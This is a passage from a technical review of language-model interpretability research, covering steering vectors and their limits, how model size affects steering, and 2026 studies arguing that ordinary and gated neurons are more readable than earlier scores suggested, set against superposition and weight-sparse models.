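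These results contradict two common assumptions: that a vector's length shows how strongly a concept is present, and that adding vectors combines their concepts. A steering direction tested at one strength therefore needs testing again at a different strength, and two directions need testing together. Models with built-in sparsity have the same problem, because their later layers are nonlinear too. In Steerling-8B, concepts add up exactly in the last step, but Guide Labs also adds their directions at earlier layers.

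One objection is that Hewitt designed the vectors to behave this way, using gradient descent to make the desired responses more likely and a KL penalty to limit other changes. A vector with thousands of coordinates can meet four requirements at once in many ways, and the search may settle on activations that ordinary text never produces. A direction that the model learned for itself had to be useful across a great deal of text, often at varying strengths and alongside many other concepts. The model's original training therefore pushed the model to treat that direction consistently, but put no such pressure on how it treats Hewitt's vectors. The circuit searches in weight-sparse models could exploit a similar freedom.

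Hewitt anticipates this objection and rejects it, arguing that averages of activations and SAE directions are also artificial, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and do less damage. Hewitt says anyone who thinks some directions are more natural should define what that means and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples. The challenge is fair, but the experiments show only that such counterexamples exist, not how common they are. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may really be linear. Raj's hallucination results are useful here because they come from ordinary mean differences, and pushing in either direction still had the same effect.

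*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. If so, successful steering with one vector is weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction for the concept.

### Are larger models harder to steer?

The evidence on how model size affects steering is limited and inconsistent. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering changed refusal less in larger models, and suggests that their extra computation outweighs the steering vector's effect. The paper covers only three models and one behaviour, which is too few to establish a trend.

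Steering strength is also hard to compare across models. If the residual stream has an average length of 100 in one model and 200 in another, a vector of length 20 is a 20% change in the first and 10% in the second. Raj therefore reports strength as a share of the stream's length.

The choice of layer can reverse the result. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) raised SAE features related to refusal in two sizes of Gemma 2. They counted a feature as a failure if no strength up to 20 increased the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

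| Model | Failed at layer 20 | Failed about 85% of the way through the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 12% | 27% |
| 9 billion parameters | 3% | 46% |

At layer 20, the larger model seems easier to steer, but that layer is 77% of the way through the smaller model and only 48% of the way through the larger one. At a similar relative depth, the larger model seems harder to steer. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, which caught only 57.5% of them, and did not measure side effects. So the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are easier to steer, but it shows that matching models by layer number can be misleading.

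The widest survey, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models did not improve and some got worse, although the original papers had reported success on a handful of models. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that single-vector methods will fail on more capable models, by analogy with people, who usually don't act on an intrusive thought. The measurements so far neither support the analogy nor rule it out.

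### Sparse and dense models under the same test

None of the studies cited here runs the same steering test on a model with built-in sparsity and a comparable dense model. AxBench and its successors use dense models, and the demonstrations in sparse models mostly lack a dense baseline. Park and colleagues compared deletions in Monet with deletions in a dense model, but deleting the experts for a subject tests whether a skill can be removed selectively, not whether steering can make the model express a concept.

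Guide Labs is well placed to fill this gap because it trained models with and without its concept module for the scaling study. It could use the named directions to steer the models that have the module, and mean differences from the same labelled text to steer the others. Testing both on new prompts, with a plain instruction as a baseline and AxBench's three ratings as the measure, would show whether building the concepts in makes steering more reliable.

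## Ordinary neurons turn out to be more readable than assumed, 2026

How much built-in sparsity helps depends on how readable dense models already are. On a description test, neurons in the Sparse Transformer's dense baselines scored much lower than its own neurons. A low score can mean that a neuron is hard to understand or that the test measures the wrong thing. In 2026, three groups studied the neurons of ordinary language models with newer methods and found them much easier to read than earlier scores suggest. If they are right, sparse training has less room to improve readability.

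### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

In January, Arora and colleagues argued that comparisons between neurons and SAE features had been biased against neurons. Earlier studies had usually treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its "neurons". That output is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream, so its coordinates are as arbitrary as the stream's. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, which are computed one step earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

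Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". To rank the neurons, they estimated how much each one adds to the gap between the two verbs' scores:

contribution = (activation on this prompt − activation on a paired prompt) × slope

The paired prompt changes the subject's grammatical number, for example to "The parent". The slope measures how much the gap grows when the neuron's activation rises by one. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and the slope is 0.3, its contribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45.

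The slope is hard to estimate in a deep network because it changes with the activation. A common method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two prompts. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds the attention patterns and some other nonlinear parts of the model fixed so that the rest behaves like a linear function. RelP takes one pass back through the network instead of ten, and it gave better rankings. They used the simplified model only for ranking and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

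The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 new pairs. When they kept about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons and set the rest to their average activations, nearly all of the MLP neurons' effect on the choice of verb remained. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features did no better at the same size, even though they could include an extra component for whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. However, the new prompts used the same four sentence templates as the original ones, and the attention heads kept running in all the tests.

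Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

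The steering results are good evidence that these neurons have the roles the researchers gave them, but the labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons is associated with words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are also fewer than a tenth of those the method found, and Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete circuits are still too big for a person to interpret easily.

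### Gated neurons and their uses

The neurons in Llama, Qwen and most other recent models differ from the simple kind in GPT-2. Each has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x), where SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

The first number acts as a gate. When the input to SiLU is strongly negative, its output is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. When the gate is open, the second number determines how strongly the neuron acts and in which direction.

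| Gate input | Second input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

A gated neuron can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs, or poles, can have different meanings. A description that mixes them may make a readable neuron look incoherent.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports focusing on strong activations, as the SoLU raters did in 2022 without checking whether the weak ones mattered. But loss is an average over text, so weak activations could still be important in rare cases.

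To find out what a neuron is for, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped its firings by these connections into "modes". Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the model uses the neuron in the same way in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

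AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that was repairable.
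- From the descriptions, the agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy comparison. A description as broad as "places in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from nearly all random text, even if it were wrong about the neuron. The simulation test is much more demanding because the predicted activations have to work in place of the neuron's real ones in the running model. However, it covers only strong firings, and Tigges and colleagues found that their descriptions become less precise as firings get weaker.

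### A rival explanation for mixed neurons

Goodfire had made a broader argument a month earlier in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata, who had started the 2023 OpenAI project that found good descriptions for fewer than 2% of GPT-2's neurons. The essay argues that most neurons that seem polysemantic are not the result of superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, it estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. It reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

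These percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against reading much into a single score.

The essay's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new triggers by extending what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a small extension of the previous one, though someone who looked only at the finished neuron would see two unrelated triggers. Superposition instead predicts that a network that runs out of room should combine concepts because they rarely occur together, whether or not they have anything in common.

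Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier that researchers often used to study neurons. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts to share neurons, the smallest versions should have shown the most of this mixing.

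The essay also withdraws a well-known example of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and researchers came to treat it as a standard case. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination, so the network was not storing it there. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

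This is a serious challenge to the early evidence, but an image classifier may not be a good guide to language models. It only has to distinguish a limited set of objects, whereas language includes an enormous number of rare facts and names, which superposition is supposed to make room for. Recursive generalization is also a flexible explanation, because people can usually find associations between two concepts after the fact, and have found coherent themes even in random directions. Following neurons through training, as Cammarata did with the least readable ones in the original InceptionV1, is a better test than looking for a connection after training.

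### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

Most descriptions of neurons are input-based, meaning they summarise the text that makes a neuron fire. But a neuron affects the model only by adding a multiple of its fixed output vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes neurons by this output instead.

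How interpretable a neuron looks can depend on whether it is judged by its input or its output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model recalls John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its input, but its output has a single effect, promoting the word "John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

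The sign matters here too, because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. If adding one unit of the vector lowers the score of "John" by 0.5, an activation of −2 raises the score by 1. Someone who read the vector without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

The two kinds of description can also disagree in the other direction. The Gemma feature for "primary" had a clear input, but raising it made the model write "school". Cammarata gives a similar case in which a neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool used only the preceding text. In many of these cases, the next word was "boat".

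The output-based verdict on the "John" neuron is still generous, because the single word it promotes can refer to two different concepts, the tool and the evangelist. Someone monitoring a model for hacking could not tell from this neuron alone which one the model was about to name.

To read output vectors, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words a vector at a given layer would make the model more likely to produce, using an average over many token positions of how small changes at that layer affect later ones. The post reports three main findings:

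- A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving outputs to other layers.
- Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The last finding shows that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable, as long as each neuron contributes something recognisable. The finding also fits with the redundancy of Llama's six "an" neurons.

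The 1% figure depends on how well the lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and propose an improved version that mostly discards those positions. The lens also translates everything into words, so it may miss other effects of a neuron, such as changes in where later attention heads attend. The vectors Hewitt trained also suggest that an output vector may not have the same meaning at every activation.

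Reading neurons this way has some practical value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats each neuron as a steering vector that the model applies in certain contexts. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods did, without training or labelled examples. Matching trained methods is a modest standard, because plain prompting beat most of them on AxBench. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers, which SAE features had also failed to match.

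### Why did neurons in small models look so much worse?

Older results suggested that most neurons were hard to interpret. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rating scale, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) also found most neurons unreadable in GPT-2. It names 27 neurons that are readable individually because they help route the computation, and classes about 3,040 others as entangled.

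Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even though the new results come from models with billions of parameters. Cammarata's image models were readable at every size, and the 2023 study of the Pythia family found that some features had their own neurons in larger models, while others were as spread out as in smaller models.

The gated design may also help. A gated neuron multiplies two signals, so it can respond to "bank" only in a text about rivers, while an ungated one has to add up the evidence for the word and the context. Arora and colleagues suggest that gates let models fit in more features while keeping activations sparse. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, but *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) suggests that ungated layers learn a form of gating during ordinary training. If so, the two designs are more alike in practice than their formulas suggest.

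The measure clearly explains part of the difference. The "John" neuron would fail an input-based test but pass an output-based one. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a 20-hour study of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also found that neurons were often interpretable once the analysis was limited to those with a large effect on the output. The tests also differ in difficulty. OpenAI's 2023 score required descriptions to predict how strongly a neuron fires, while Goodfire's 95% is for distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random ones.

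No one seems to have run the same test on old and new models to separate these explanations. For built-in sparsity, the most useful version would score the neurons of the Sparse Transformer and its dense baselines by their outputs. The existing scores are all based on inputs, and those models are small and ungated. An output-based test might show a smaller advantage for sparse training, or it might show that sparse training made the outputs cleaner too.

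### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it holds across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
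|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed falls as the models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than that share falls, so one would have to read more neurons to explain a single token. At most 40 neurons fire on each token in the main Sparse Transformer, although that model only writes children's stories.

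The same study suggests that Goodfire's model looks sparser than it is. Besides the experts that the router picks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

Routing can also make neurons look more selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons responded to few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Herbst and colleagues' comparison of experts had a similar weakness. Routing in Goodfire's model depends much less on token identity, so the effect may not apply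 there, but inneratom-ai have not yet tested this.

None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job. But a model that uses 286,000 neurons on a token would be much harder to understand than the phrase "already clean" implies, even if each of those neurons is readable.

### Objections to neuron circuits and modes

Arora and colleagues tested their circuits by setting thousands of other neurons to their average values at once, which carries some of the same risk as pruning a weight-sparse model. The risk is smaller here because they ranked neurons one by one instead of searching for any combination that gives the right answer. The adversarial test that Braun and colleagues used would be a stricter check.

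Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. A network with random weights is a useful control for neuron descriptions. Its neurons will still fire more on some tokens than others, so a good describer might predict their firing fairly well. The simulation test would be much harder to pass, because ablating a neuron does no real damage in a network that predicts nothing.

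Another objection is that sorting a neuron's firings into modes concedes that the neuron can't be read on its own. If it means Colorado on some tokens and tornadoes on others, researchers have to look at the rest of the network to interpret its activation, which is the difficulty that led them to SAEs. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but reply that the modes are few and that the model separates them through the other neurons involved, so researchers can use the same connections to tell them apart. They also point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what one treats as a single concept.

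That is a reasonable answer for understanding ordinary text. It is weaker for safety, because weighting modes by their overall effect gives little weight to rare ones, which may be the ones that matter. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes the related objection that an explanation is valuable for predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It proposes repeating Goodfire's tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

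### Superposition outside the neurons

Readable neurons would not refute the superposition hypothesis as a whole. Polysemantic neurons are only one possible sign of superposition, as the title of the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* states. Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 channels. At most 4,096 output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so most of the neurons' output vectors must overlap with others, even if every neuron has a single function.

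*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes this middle position. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference, which a model probably couldn't correct efficiently enough to make it worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that Braun and colleagues found fewer active parts than neurons in their model's MLP layers. One would expect more parts if the neurons were performing many more computations than there are neurons.

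In an August 2026 note on interference weights in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team replaced the neurons of a one-layer model with transcoder features, partly because it still treats neurons as polysemantic. The model has 2.9 million parameters, so it may belong with the small models whose neurons always looked hard to interpret. The findings about connections are harder to dismiss. The version with transcoder features has about 331 million direct connections. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, but the helpful connections still outnumbered the original model's parameters, so many of them must overlap.

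Weight sparsity still has an advantage even when ordinary neurons are readable, because it can produce circuits small enough for a person to check by hand. When Arora and colleagues traced subject–verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to recover just over 80% of the neurons' effect. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model, the circuit that closes a quotation mark has nine connections. The tasks and models are too different for an exact comparison, and counting connections favours sparse models.
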